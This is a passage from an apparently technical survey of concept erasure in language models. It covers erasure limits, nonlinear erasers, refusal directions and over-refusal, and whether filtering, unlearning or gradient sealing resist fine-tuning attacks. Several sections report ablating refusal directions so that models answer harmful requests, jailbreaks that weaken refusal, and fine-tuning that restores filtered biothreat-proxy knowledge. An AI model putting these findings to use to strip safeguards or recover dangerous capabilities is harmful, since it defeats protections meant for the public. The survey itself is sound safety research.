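With perfect erasure, I(R; Z) is zero, and the remaining term can't exceed H(X | Z). The minimum loss is therefore H(X) − H(X | Z), the mutual information between the representation and the concept. For a concept with two values, this is at most one bit.

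Even one bit can be the information a task needs, as when a profession is strongly associated with gender. The limit also isn't always attainable. Suppose the whole representation is one yes-or-no entry that agrees with gender 90% of the time. Then H(X | Z) is 0.47 bits, but any output that depends on the entry also depends on gender, so perfect erasure preserves none of the entry's information.

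*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* avoids such cases by assuming that the class-conditional distributions have disjoint supports, so no vector occurs in both classes. The vector then determines the class, and the eraser can always choose the right map. This assumption roughly holds for gender in BERT's representations of the biographies, where a probe is right 99.4% of the time, but not for the dialect tweets. MUtE's theory instead lets the classes overlap everywhere, but it also assumes a classifier that never errs, which is impossible when classes overlap. Saillenfest presents this assumption as an idealization.

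When the classes have disjoint supports, an eraser reaches the limit if each class has the same list of probabilities attached to different vectors. The eraser maps vectors of equal probability, one from each class, to the same output. Anyone who knows the class can then recover the original vector exactly from that output.

When the lists differ, deterministic erasers can't reach the limit, but random ones can. The paper allows random erasers, yet it states that the limit can't be reached in this case. Suppose the men's vectors have probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, the women's have 0.9 and 0.1, and the eraser has three outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The first men's vector goes to the first output, and the second is split at random between the other two. The common women's vector is split at random between the first two outputs, and the rare one goes to the third. Both classes then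 have the same distribution over the outputs, and the output and class together still identify the original vector. This eraser retains 0.73 bits, the full H(X | Z). If the target is instead the men's own distribution, which has only two outputs, the best map retains 0.55 bits.

The paper's algorithm uses either one of the class distributions or a distribution found by numerical search as its target, and chooses a random map that retains as much as it can. On synthetic data, it erased the concept but reached the limit on retention only when the classes had equal lists.

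The paper also erased religion from GPT-4 text embeddings of online comments. According to its plots, religion was much harder to recover than after earlier methods, while the erased vectors were about as useful for reconstructing the originals as those from other nonlinear methods. Toxicity scores computed from the erased vectors depended less on religion and were slightly less accurate. But these embeddings have 3,072 entries, and the algorithm has to estimate each class's distribution from a finite sample. The erasure is perfect for the estimated distributions, but the paper tested it on the actual ones only with a probe.

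### Erasers trained toward independence

Training an eraser requires a measure of dependence to minimize, and three of the methods below use essentially the same one. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the two classes' average features under a feature map φ, which turns a vector into a very long, possibly infinite list of nonlinear features. For suitable feature maps, such as the one behind the Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two classes have identical distributions. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) adds up the squared covariances between features of the vector and features of the concept. For a concept with two values, HSIC is a constant times the squared MMD, for the same reason that zero covariance and equal means are equivalent in the linear case.

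*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents LEOPARD, a method that minimizes the MMD with an orthogonal projection. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. The best version applies an orthogonal form of LEACE first, because otherwise training has difficulty removing strong linear signals. Zero MMD would prove independence, but no theorem guarantees that some projection reaches it while keeping anything useful. A projection can only delete directions, so it has to delete many when the classes differ in shape along many of them.

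Obliviator trains a series of neural networks to minimize the HSIC between their output and the concept. Each network also maximizes the HSIC between its output and the original representation and, optionally, the task label. Between networks, a separate step selects features that are related to the task and uncorrelated with the concept. Earlier kernel methods computed nonlinear features and applied linear erasure to them, so a further nonlinear function could still recover the concept. Obliviator instead penalizes the final output's dependence on the concept. This makes the problem non-convex, with no closed-form solution, and training is not guaranteed to find the optimum.

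MANCE, from Avitan and colleagues, uses a probe instead of a measure of dependence to guide its edits, and retrains the probe every eight rounds. To keep each vector close to natural ones, it moves the vector only along directions in which nearby unedited vectors also vary, and each step covers at most a fraction of the distance to those neighbors. This constraint is meant to preserve other information and does not guarantee anything about leakage.

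The conditional autoencoder of Simai and colleagues comes closest to a theorem. Its encoder produces a code of 512 numbers, and training minimizes the decoder's error in rebuilding the representation from the code and the concept label, plus a multiple of the HSIC between the code and the concept. Rebuilding is the right goal for preservation, because for an independent code R

I(R; X) = H(X | Z) − H(X | R, Z)

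so the code is as informative as possible when the code and the label together determine the original. Obliviator's use of HSIC for preservation is less well founded, as Simai and colleagues prove that two codes can have the same HSIC with the original and yet contain different amounts of information about it.

Their main theorem assumes that each representation is an invertible function of the concept and a factor U that is independent of it. Under this assumption, perfect reconstruction and perfect independence together guarantee that the code retains exactly H(X | Z). This is the favorable case of the previous section, because invertibility means that no vector occurs in both classes, and the independence of U makes the classes the same up to relabeling. A second theorem covers imperfect reconstruction, but it bounds only how much information about U is lost. No theorem shows that a small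 training loss limits what a probe can recover.

The table compares these methods on gender in BERT's representations of the biographies. The Obliviator figures are Simai and colleagues' measurements. About 54% of the biographies belong to the larger gender class.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | small network |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | small network |
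| MUtE | 53.2% | 70.2% | small network |
| Obliviator without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | five hidden layers |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | five hidden layers |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | five hidden layers |

The autoencoder clearly preserves more than Obliviator under the same test. Comparing it with MUtE is harder because MUtE was tested with a different probe, a standard network from a software library trained for at most twenty passes through the data. Simai and colleagues trained a deeper probe three times, for up to 200 passes each, and kept the best result. They also reported the best of five training runs for each eraser, which favors all the methods they tested. On other language models, the autoencoder didn't always reduce the probe's accuracy to near chance. For a Llama model, it kept profession accuracy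 at about 81%, but the probe still identified gender correctly 63% of the time.

On the dialect tweets, probe accuracy was 50.2% and sentiment accuracy was 71.0% after MUtE. After LEOPARD with fifteen dimensions, they were 57.2% and 70.2%, which supports the concern that a projection isn't flexible enough for some concepts. The other methods were tested on different versions of this dataset.

MANCE has no entry in the table because Avitan and colleagues tested other language models and limited how much accuracy a control task could lose. With a limit of one percentage point, MANCE with its two preliminary stages left probe accuracy 1.6 points above the majority rate, compared with 4.3 points for Obliviator. But MANCE stayed within the limit in only 33 of 39 settings. The paper's tables disagree about Obliviator, with one showing that it stayed within the limit in all 39 settings and another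 in 13. The zero leakage at looser limits also calls for some caution, because the researchers picked the round for each setting whose probe accuracy on the test data was closest to the majority rate. With 2,400 test examples, chance alone moves accuracy by about one point, so the best of many rounds will look better than it is.

### Why a failed probe is weak evidence

If a probe has balanced accuracy a, the total variation distance is at least 2a − 1, apart from sampling error. A failed probe sets no upper limit on that distance, because a better probe might still succeed. A proof of independence applies to every possible probe, including those nobody has tried.

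A probe can become less accurate even when no information has been removed, as Simai and colleagues found in experiments with toxic text. They used MiMiC to change a language model's internal vectors, applying the same affine map to every vector. The map is invertible, so it can't remove information. Yet a newly trained probe's accuracy in detecting toxic prompts fell from 86.8% to 71.3%. After they undid the map, another new probe reached 84.9%, so the map had only made the information harder for that kind of probe to learn.

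Different probes can also disagree. After the autoencoder had erased dialect from a balanced set of tweets, a four-layer network identified it with 52.9% accuracy. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which looks at the most similar training examples, reached 57.3%, which implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.15. The choice of score can even reverse the ranking of two erasure methods. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's tests on the biographies, a probe predicted gender less accurately after LEOPARD with 50 dimensions (54.1%) than after FaRM, an earlier neural method (58.8%), but FaRM had erased gender more thoroughly as measured by description length, which reflects how hard the concept is to learn.

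A small HSIC doesn't guarantee that the concept has been removed either. With a fixed Gaussian kernel, dividing every vector by a large number brings HSIC close to zero without losing any information, just as it shrinks the Wasserstein distance. Simai and colleagues prevent this failure by rescaling every code to length one before measuring HSIC.

They also tested independence directly on held-out tweets. The test computes the HSIC between codes and labels, then shuffles the labels 500 times to see how large it would be by chance. If the codes were independent of dialect, about one test in twenty would reject independence. With 1,000 tweets per test, none of the twenty tests rejected it. With 2,000, four did, and with 5,000, thirteen did on one dataset and ten on another. Erasure had reduced HSIC by a factor of at least 67, but some dependence remained that the smaller samples had missed.

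## What has erasure shown about refusal?

Tests of an eraser usually measure what a probe can still recover, while experiments on refusal remove a direction and measure what the model does. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on one direction. Removing it made chat models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes a 2025 paper that complicated this result by finding families of directions that can each control refusal.

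### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven categories of refusal in three open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Six categories concern safety or policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Four cover requests that the model can't carry out or make sense of, such as transcribing a recording it can't hear. The last covers harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses.

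The direction for each category was the difference in means between requests of that kind and ordinary requests. The similarity between two directions was measured by their cosine, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On Gemma, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were close, at 0.92, while those for wrongly refused requests and incomplete requests were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the differences between categories, because directions computed from small random samples of the same data had a cosine of about 0.96 with the direction from the full data.

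Removing one refusal category's direction leaves 87% of the length of another category's difference in means if the cosine between the two directions is 0.5, and about 40% even if it is 0.92. Linear guardedness for one kind of refusal therefore doesn't guarantee it for the others.

Steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the representation, gave a much simpler result. At high strength, almost any of the eleven directions made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. The exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had less effect on Llama and essentially none on Qwen. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control, though some of the similarity comes from steering so strongly that the refusal rate can't rise further. At moderate strength on Gemma, all eleven directions gave refusal rates above 90% on harmful requests, but the rates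 on harmless ones ranged from 38% to 82%.

The directions also affected the reasons the models gave for refusing. Gemma normally refuses to explain human taxidermy, saying it is illegal. When steered along a direction for requests beyond its abilities, it replied that an AI can't perform taxidermy.

To explain the common effect, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a representation as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. Steering with only ten refusal-related features per category again raised refusal of both harmful and harmless requests, while steering with random features had much less effect. The categories' directions thus seem to be different mixtures of largely the same features, so steering strongly along any of them activates the shared ones. The number of shared features is uncertain. Joad and colleagues count about 880 that rank in the top 1,000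 for all eleven categories, but their tables show pairs of categories with as few as 731 in common, so the true number must be lower.

The shared control may be fairly shallow. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) finds that the refusal direction in one small model combines several features. Only one of them causes the refusal, and it does so by producing the refusal's first word. Zhao and colleagues likewise suggest that the refusal direction mostly triggers the words of a refusal.

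Joad and colleagues also removed a direction derived from safety refusals. On Gemma, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 15% or less in all six safety categories. In the four non-safety categories, they report that the three models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests, although individual results range from 11% to 49%. Only Gemma's results, 34% to 45%, can be compared with the unedited model, because the test used requests that Gemma had refused, and the paper doesn't report how often the other two models refused them before the edit. So on Gemma, removing the direction also eliminated more than half of the non-safety refusals. Safety and non-safety refusals share a large component, but non-safety refusals also depend on something else.

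Removing a direction estimated from a single category did far less. On Gemma, removing any one of these directions reversed at most 14% of refusals in a test covering all the categories, though adding any one of them was enough to cause refusal. These results are compatible. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two signals exceeds 1, and both signals are 2 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. Adding 2 to either signal makes the model refuse everything, but setting either one to zero changes nothing because the other is still enough to cause refusal.

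The paper's summary reports that a direction estimated from all eleven categories reversed 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. In the paper's detailed tables, however, that direction averages only 35% to 46%, and the higher figures belong to other directions. The result of an ablation evidently depends heavily on how researchers estimate the direction, so a failed ablation is weak evidence that refusal isn't linear.

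### Refusing harmless requests

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) examines over-refusal, such as declining to translate an alarming sentence. The researchers estimated a separate refusal direction for each task, such as translation or sentiment analysis, and measured how much of this set of directions a single direction could capture. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the best single direction captured 79.7% of the set for harmful requests but only 46.9% for over-refusals. The representation of a wrongly refused translation request stayed close to those of other translation requests, and the small shift accompanying refusal differed from task to task.

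They also removed the direction for harmful requests, which reduced refusal of those requests from 65% to 20% and over-refusal from 55% to 25%. When they instead fitted a correction to each task, over-refusal fell to zero and refusal of harmful requests was 30%.

Harmful-request refusal is therefore close to linear in this model, in that one direction accounts for most of it. The evidence that over-refusal is different is weaker. Removing the harmful-request direction still eliminated more than half of the over-refusals. The gap in coverage was 32.8 percentage points on Llama but only 4.3 and 6.2 on the other two models, so Maskey and colleagues treat the over-refusal result as established only for Llama. A linear probe might still be able to detect over-refusal, since each task may have its own direction. A linear eraser can also remove several directions at once.

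The refusal direction may also depend on language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) finds that the Belarusian direction is closely aligned with the English one, while the Bashkir direction is almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine of about −0.01. Part of the difference may come from where the researchers measured, because the Bashkir signal is strongest in a different part of the network. Either way, equal means on English requests would not guarantee equal means on Bashkir ones.

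### What a change in behavior shows

If removing a direction changes how often a model refuses, and removing random directions doesn't, then refusal depended on the component along that direction, which a linear probe could read. This inference also requires that the model still works after the removal. In the open model GPT-OSS, Reblitz-Richardson found one direction whose removal eliminated 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. Among single directions whose removal left the output coherent, the best eliminated 4% of refusals.

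Such a change doesn't show that the signal was the only one. On a set of clearly harmful requests, Reblitz-Richardson's edit reduced the refusal rate from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100% to zero in a Qwen model, but only from 90% to 47.5% in a Llama model. When he removed the same direction from OLMo-3 in a more limited way, refusal rose from 62% to 78%. Of 100 harmful requests, the model refused 33 that it had previously answered and answered 17 that it had previously refused. Removing random directions changed none of these decisions. The direction affected refusal, but how the rate changed depended on how he removed it.

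Other studies found more direct evidence of redundancy. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two ways of selecting a small set of neurons that is enough to produce refusal. Both worked, but the sets they selected overlapped by only 3% to 6%. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) identified, in each of four models, a minority of components that reproduced most or all of the effect of steering toward refusal. In two of the models, the remaining components alone could still produce 18% and 35% of the effect. Measurements on an unedited model may also miss some refusal features. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) that found features which stay inactive until something suppresses earlier ones.

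A loss of refusal also doesn't show that the model has lost its knowledge of harm. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates can't distinguish a damaged representation of harm from a failure to use an intact one. Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusal, weaken the refusal signal without reversing the model's internal assessment of harm. A detector they built from this assessment caught 75% of one type of jailbreak on a Qwen model, while a separate model trained to detect unsafe requests caught 17.8%. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe partway through a model strongly identified requests as harmful, yet changing a single later step of the computation could switch the model between refusing and answering.

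After Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction, the probe for moral content stayed accurate in Qwen and Llama, as it had in OLMo-3. This is only indirect evidence about knowledge of harm, because the signal that tracks harm lies mostly outside the directions that carry moral content. Moral judgments hardly changed in OLMo-3 and stayed about as accurate in Qwen, but their accuracy fell from 75% to 60% in Llama. Removing only half of the component in Llama already worsened judgment, while the refusal rate was still 90%. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect on judgment. Llama's refusal direction therefore seems to carry information that the model also uses for other purposes, so removing it can impair more than refusal.

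### Other channels inside the model

*Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* reports that matching distributions removed refusal more fully than removing a direction did. Matching distributions also offers the stronger guarantee in principle, but that guarantee covers only what the model computes from the erased representation alone, and a language model rarely computes its answer from a single representation.

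Let R be the erased representation, S everything else that the later layers can read, and Z whether the request is harmful. For any output Y computed from R and S, the data-processing inequality gives

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; R, S) = I(Z; R) + I(Z; S | R)

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The second term can still be as large as H(Z), in which case the later layers can recover harmfulness completely.

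In a transformer, the architecture these models use, S is large. The model keeps a separate representation for each token (a word or part of a word), and attention layers carry information between tokens. If an eraser edits only one token's representation, the next attention layer can restore the concept from the others.

Erasing the concept from each token separately doesn't solve this, for the same reason that repairing attributes one at a time doesn't. If the two coordinates in the earlier four-cluster example belonged to different tokens, neither token alone would reveal the class, but a later layer with access to both could still recover it every time.

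The guarantee would hold if the representations of all the tokens at one layer were jointly independent of harmfulness and nothing bypassed that layer. This is much harder to achieve. A request of 100 tokens with 4,096 numbers each has 409,600 entries, and distributions with more entries are harder to estimate. The model also writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token passes through the early layers. Attention there can bring in information from the request before erasure, so the new token's representation can contain the concept again. The eraser would have to treat every new token too and keep the whole growing set independent of harmfulness.

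Removing one direction from every token at every layer blocks only that direction, so later layers may still recover the concept in other ways.

The evidence suggests that these channels matter for refusal. Reblitz-Richardson found that, in the models he studied, information about a request's content and the decision to refuse are mostly in different places, and attention connects them. In OLMo-3, many attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, contribute to the decision. The most important head accounted for 11.7% of the total contribution he measured, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. Even perfect erasure where the decision forms would leave the information about harm in the representations of the request's words.

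## Does removed information stay removed when the weights are retrained?

The guarantees of erasure and repair apply only while a model's weights stay fixed. Neither sets a minimum on how long it takes to bring back a removed behavior by retraining. Even if a layer's output carries no information about a label, one training update can be enough to restore that information. Some methods slow relearning by changing how training proceeds, but the evidence for them comes mostly from tests against particular attacks.

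### Leaving out the eraser

In most of the experiments so far, the eraser runs as a separate step, so anyone who holds the weights can skip it without any training, even if the eraser is perfect. MUtE, the conditional autoencoder and transport maps in general can be skipped this way because they are nonlinear or need a class label, and so don't merge into a network's ordinary layers.

A linear eraser can become part of the weights. Suppose a layer multiplies the representation by a matrix M. Instead of ablating the direction u before this layer, a developer can replace M with

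M(I − uuᵀ) = M − (Mu)uᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. The layer's outputs are the same as with a separate eraser, but the released file contains no eraser to leave out. What it lacks is the vector Mu, the layer's response to the ablated direction. An attacker with a copy of the original model can put this vector back, and one without a copy has to relearn it.

Other methods change the weights more extensively. Unlearning fine-tunes a finished model until it does badly on a chosen subject, data filtering removes the subject from the training data beforehand, and a model can also be trained so that its refusals withstand ablation. How durable each change is depends on how much training it takes to undo it. The finding that LEACE slows learning doesn't show how much that is, because the networks in those experiments were trained on erased data, and an attacker can use unerased data.

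### Recovery time and certificates

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack as a dataset, an optimizer, a step-size rule and a choice of which weights to train. The attack's recovery time is the smallest number of updates that brings the expected loss on the attacker's data to a set level ε or below. A certificate is a lower bound on the recovery time of every attack in a stated family, computed from some property of the released model. A certificate of one update is uninformative, because any attack that hasn't already succeeded needs at least one. Rosati and colleagues ask whether mutual information can ever justify a larger certificate.

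Distributional erasure reduces the mutual information between the representation and the label to zero. Filtering concerns a different quantity, the mutual information between the weights and a harmful dataset drawn at random, which is zero if filtering keeps that whole dataset out of training. The model can still know the subject in that case, because safe text can teach much of the same biology without depending on which documents the harmful dataset happened to contain.

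Recovery time can also vary when the weights retain all the information. In one of their examples, a model with a single weight trains once on a harmful example labeled +1 or −1 and many times on safe examples labeled 0. Each safe update shrinks the weight but never changes its sign, so the harmful label can always be read from the sign. Suppose the original training uses a step size of 0.5 and the attack uses 0.1. The attack then needs 12 updates to bring the loss down to 0.01 if the harmful example came last, and 19 if ten safe examples followed it.

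### The same function, different gradients

Many settings of the weights compute the same function. In a toy model with output abx, where a and b are weights and x is the input, doubling a and halving b leaves every output unchanged, so the mutual information between the output and any label is also unchanged. But the output's derivative is bx with respect to a and ax with respect to b, so the first halves and the second doubles, and gradient descent then updates the weights differently.

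More generally, let A be an invertible matrix that changes the weights from θ to Aθ without changing the loss, so that L(Aθ) = L(θ) for every θ. By the chain rule, the gradient at Aθ is (A⁻¹)ᵀ∇L(θ). Run gradient descent from the changed weights with step size η, and translate each step back to the original weights by multiplying by A⁻¹. The update becomes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η A⁻¹(A⁻¹)ᵀ ∇L(θₜ)

Ordinary gradient descent has the identity matrix in place of A⁻¹(A⁻¹)ᵀ, so the change of weights lengthens steps in some directions and shortens them in others. In the toy model, steps in a become one quarter as long and steps in b four times as long.

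A certificate based only on mutual information assigns the same minimum recovery time to all these versions of the model. Since that minimum has to be valid for each version, it can't exceed the recovery time of the fastest. The attacker may also be able to convert the released model into a version that recovers quickly before training begins. This doesn't rule out a useful certificate, because every version of some model might recover slowly. Ruling it out requires a model that has no information about the removed concept and still recovers it quickly.

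### No information, and recovery in one update

Rosati and colleagues build such a model from a layer of the form

Z = Wφ(x) + b

where φ(x) is a vector of features from earlier layers, W is a matrix of weights and b is a constant vector. Set W to zero. The output is now b for every input, so it is independent of any label, which is exact distributional erasure. But the derivative of the i-th output with respect to the weight Wᵢⱼ is φⱼ(x), which doesn't involve W. Setting W to zero has left every one of these derivatives as it was.

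To see how quickly the layer can recover, suppose the attacker minimizes the squared loss ½E‖Wφ + b − y‖² for labels y. The gradient with respect to W is

E[(Wφ + b − y)φᵀ]

If the features are whitened, so that E[φ] = 0 and E[φφᵀ] = I, this simplifies to W − E[yφᵀ]. At W = 0, one step of size one gives

W = 0 − (0 − E[yφᵀ]) = E[yφᵀ]

and the same step moves b to E[y]. These are exactly the least-squares weights, the best linear prediction of the labels from the features. The same step leads there from any starting W, so erasing the layer doesn't cost the attacker a single extra update.

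The smallest example in the paper has an input x that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, a label equal to x, and an output ax. With a = 0, the output is always 0 and carries no information about the label. One gradient step of size 1 then sets a to 1 and the loss to zero. The same thing can happen in a working model, since a separate predictor with its own weights can make useful predictions throughout. So even exact distributional erasure, where the mutual information is zero, can't guarantee that recovery takes more than one update.

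Retraining can also undo a linear eraser that has been merged into the next layer. The released matrix M(I − uuᵀ) multiplies the unerased representation x, so its gradient can include x's component along the erased direction u, and training can restore Mu. A separate eraser would prevent this if it stayed in place, but an attacker has no reason to leave it there.

Recovery takes longer when the features have very unequal variances. Suppose two uncorrelated, centered features have variances 100 and 1. A step size above 0.02 makes training diverge. At 0.01, the error along the lower-variance feature shrinks by only 1% per update, so reducing it tenfold takes about 230 updates. An attacker can avoid this delay by whitening the features first. Retraining from zero information can also fail entirely. If a and b are both zero in the toy model abx, both derivatives are zero and gradient descent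 never changes the weights, although an attacker could still change them by hand.

Rosati and colleagues tested whether retraining recovers removed information, using a frozen language model with 160 million parameters. They added a small layer whose output was constant at release, then trained only part of that layer to sort news stories into four topics. The median of five runs reached 70% validation accuracy after one update. When they first shrank the features to 2% of their original size, it took 306 updates, and at 1.5% or less no run reached 70% within 500. The released outputs were identical in every case. Shrinking the features offers no real protection, because a suitably larger step size exactly cancels the delay.

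They also trained a small BERT model on news topics, then scrubbed its knowledge of two of them by making their representations resemble those of other topics. A logistic probe could extract 0.115 nats of information from the scrubbed model's last layer and 0.140 nats from a model with random weights. Yet the scrubbed model recovered in about 252 updates on average, while the random one hadn't recovered after 1,000. In one run, changing the scrubbed model's weights without changing its function cut its recovery time from 280 updates to 25.

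### Filtered and unfiltered models

The best-known evidence that removing information makes a model resistant to relearning it comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained several terms from a long list, about 8% of the main training data. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge used as a proxy for dangerous biology, the unfiltered model scored 53% and the strictly filtered model scored 40%. Chance is 25%. The filtering didn't noticeably lower scores on unrelated tests.

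O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects, for up to 10,000 updates. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered baseline. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred updates. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's representations of harmful text, but didn't have this effect on the filtered models.

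Rosati and colleagues used a different attack on the strictly filtered and unfiltered models. They trained each model on 1,173 of the test's own 1,273 questions and held back the other 100. Each attack made one pass through the training questions, updating all the weights 293 times with plain stochastic gradient descent. They ran the attack three times per model, changing only the order of the questions. They also attacked a rescaled version of each model, which had the same outputs but different gradients. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the three runs.

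| Model | Median updates to 60% training accuracy | Final training accuracy | Final held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9 ± 1.8% | 60.0 ± 2.2% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 225 | 61.5 ± 7.6% | 42.7 ± 5.4% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5 ± 5.0% | 45.3 ± 4.1% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 125 | 69.3 ± 4.4% | 54.0 ± 5.0% |

Rescaling alone made the unfiltered model about as hard to attack as the filtered one, so a gap of this size can arise without removing any information. Slow recovery is therefore not by itself evidence that information is gone. The paper's introduction calls the original results artifacts of the parameterization, but the runs don't fully support that claim. The rescaled filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions but was still six points behind on the held-out ones. By the paper's own argument, the proper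 comparison is between the fastest version of each model. The paper doesn't test an unfiltered model rescaled to learn quickly, so filtering might still have an advantage in that comparison.

The attack also measured something different from the original one. O'Brien and colleagues had found that three other language models could answer 405 of the 1,273 questions from the answer choices alone. Training on such questions can teach a model both biology and how the test is written. Also, 293 updates on test questions can't show what 10,000 updates on scientific papers would do to a rescaled model. Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this amount of training.

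In an earlier test with other settings, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*) varied the learning rate and counted the updates needed to exceed 60% on WMDP-Bio. At the highest rate, the filtered model took about 126 updates, far fewer than the original 10,000 might suggest. At a third of that rate, it still scored only 48% after 510 updates. A Llama model treated with RMU, a common unlearning method, took about 23 updates at the highest rate. The two started from different base models, so the comparison is rough, but filtering still looks harder to undo than unlearning.

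O'Brien (2026) has since written that the original paper may have painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering, because attackers can fine-tune a filtered model on relevant data or put the missing information in the prompt. The post doesn't discuss rescaling. The original experiments had already shown that filtered models answer well when the prompt includes a passage containing the answer, and that no defense tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

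The theorem concerns only mutual information, so it doesn't show that removal is useless or that every filtered model recovers quickly. If filtering makes the weights independent of certain facts, then by the data-processing inequality a retrained model can contain those facts only if the attacker's data supply them. This may matter in practice, since O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But the guarantee concerns which data an attacker needs, not how many updates, and it doesn't cover facts that follow from general knowledge. Erasing a representation gives no such guarantee, because the weights of earlier layers can still contain the facts.

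Filtering seems less likely to help with refusal. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, whose training data had been cleaned of toxic and harmful text. These models weren't consistently harder to fine-tune toward harmful behavior than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as complying with harmful requests.

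### Suppressing a subject during training

*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi trained models of up to about one billion parameters from scratch, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary training updates, they took one step that increased the model's loss on the most medical of the removed documents. To measure resistance to retraining, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers. The attacker could choose the best learning rate and schedule for each model.

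The largest model needed 2.09 million fine-tuning tokens to recover after filtering and suppression, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone, a ratio of 20.36. The ratio was about 3 for the smallest model, which has 113 million parameters, and grew with model size. These figures are averages over three fine-tuning runs, but Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once. Every model eventually recovered, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data.

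Low performance at release didn't predict this resistance. Before fine-tuning, applying RMU to the largest filtered model had damaged its answers to medical questions slightly more than suppression did. But the RMU model recovered after 0.15 million tokens of fine-tuning, about a fourteenth of what the suppressed model needed. On the smallest model, suppression raised the medical loss at release by 10.99 when it shared the optimizer's running averages with ordinary training, and by 0.47 when it didn't. The two versions took almost the same amount of fine-tuning to recover, 1.62 and 1.66 times as much as the model with filtering alone.

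A model can also appear to resist recovery only because its general behavior has collapsed. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found this in some of the eleven unlearned versions of a Llama model it attacked. That doesn't explain the suppression result, as the largest model's loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's, though its loss on biology questions, the closest subject to medicine, rose by 0.59.

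Suppression changes the training path, but it imposes no explicit limit on later gradients or step sizes. Glarou and Jaggi measured slower recovery but didn't prove that suppression guarantees it. They leave open why recovery slows, and their attacks don't cover every possible modification of the weights.

### Making the gradients small

Gradient sealing acts on the derivatives that the one-step construction leaves intact. Many units in a language model have a derivative close to zero when their input is very negative, so little gradient passes through them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this property in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. They briefly fine-tune a throwaway copy of the model on the forbidden subject to find the units whose inputs rise most. They then train the original model to make those units' inputs strongly negative,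 while also suppressing forbidden answers and preserving ordinary performance.

They prove a bound on what one small gradient step can achieve:

gain in forbidden skill ≤ η · K · ‖g_S‖ + a term of order η²

Here g_S is the part of the attacker's gradient in the directions that affect the forbidden skill, and K limits how fast that skill can change with the weights. A certificate requires this kind of bound on the attacker's progress, but this bound covers a single step and assumes that the relevant directions separate cleanly from the rest. Li and colleagues don't prove that sealing keeps g_S small throughout an attack. In one model, sealing reduced the average derivative of the selected units by only about 24% on forbidden text and 11% on ordinary text.

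The measured gains from sealing are modest and uneven. Li and colleagues used questions about a set of authors that the model had never seen, and scored out of 100 how much of the answers an attacker could extract after fine-tuning. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the highest score among attacks that preserved ordinary performance was 50.1 without a defense, 30.5 with the best alternative, and 27.9 with sealing. For a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, sealing lowered that score only from 98.5 to 98.4. On a smaller Qwen model, sealing's lead over the nearest alternative shrank as the attack continued.

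On WMDP-Bio, a sealed model scored 34.1% after 125 updates and an RMU model scored 34.8%, against 65.4% for the undefended model. In the learning-rate tests, however, a Llama model treated with RMU passed 60% within 40 updates at every rate except the lowest. The models and attacks differed, but the contrast suggests that the sealing experiment used a fairly weak attack. Recovery also depends on the attacker's data. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a model can seem robust when the attacker trains only on material the model was meant to keep, but regain most of the forgotten content once the attacker also has examples of it.

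### Making the loss surface steep

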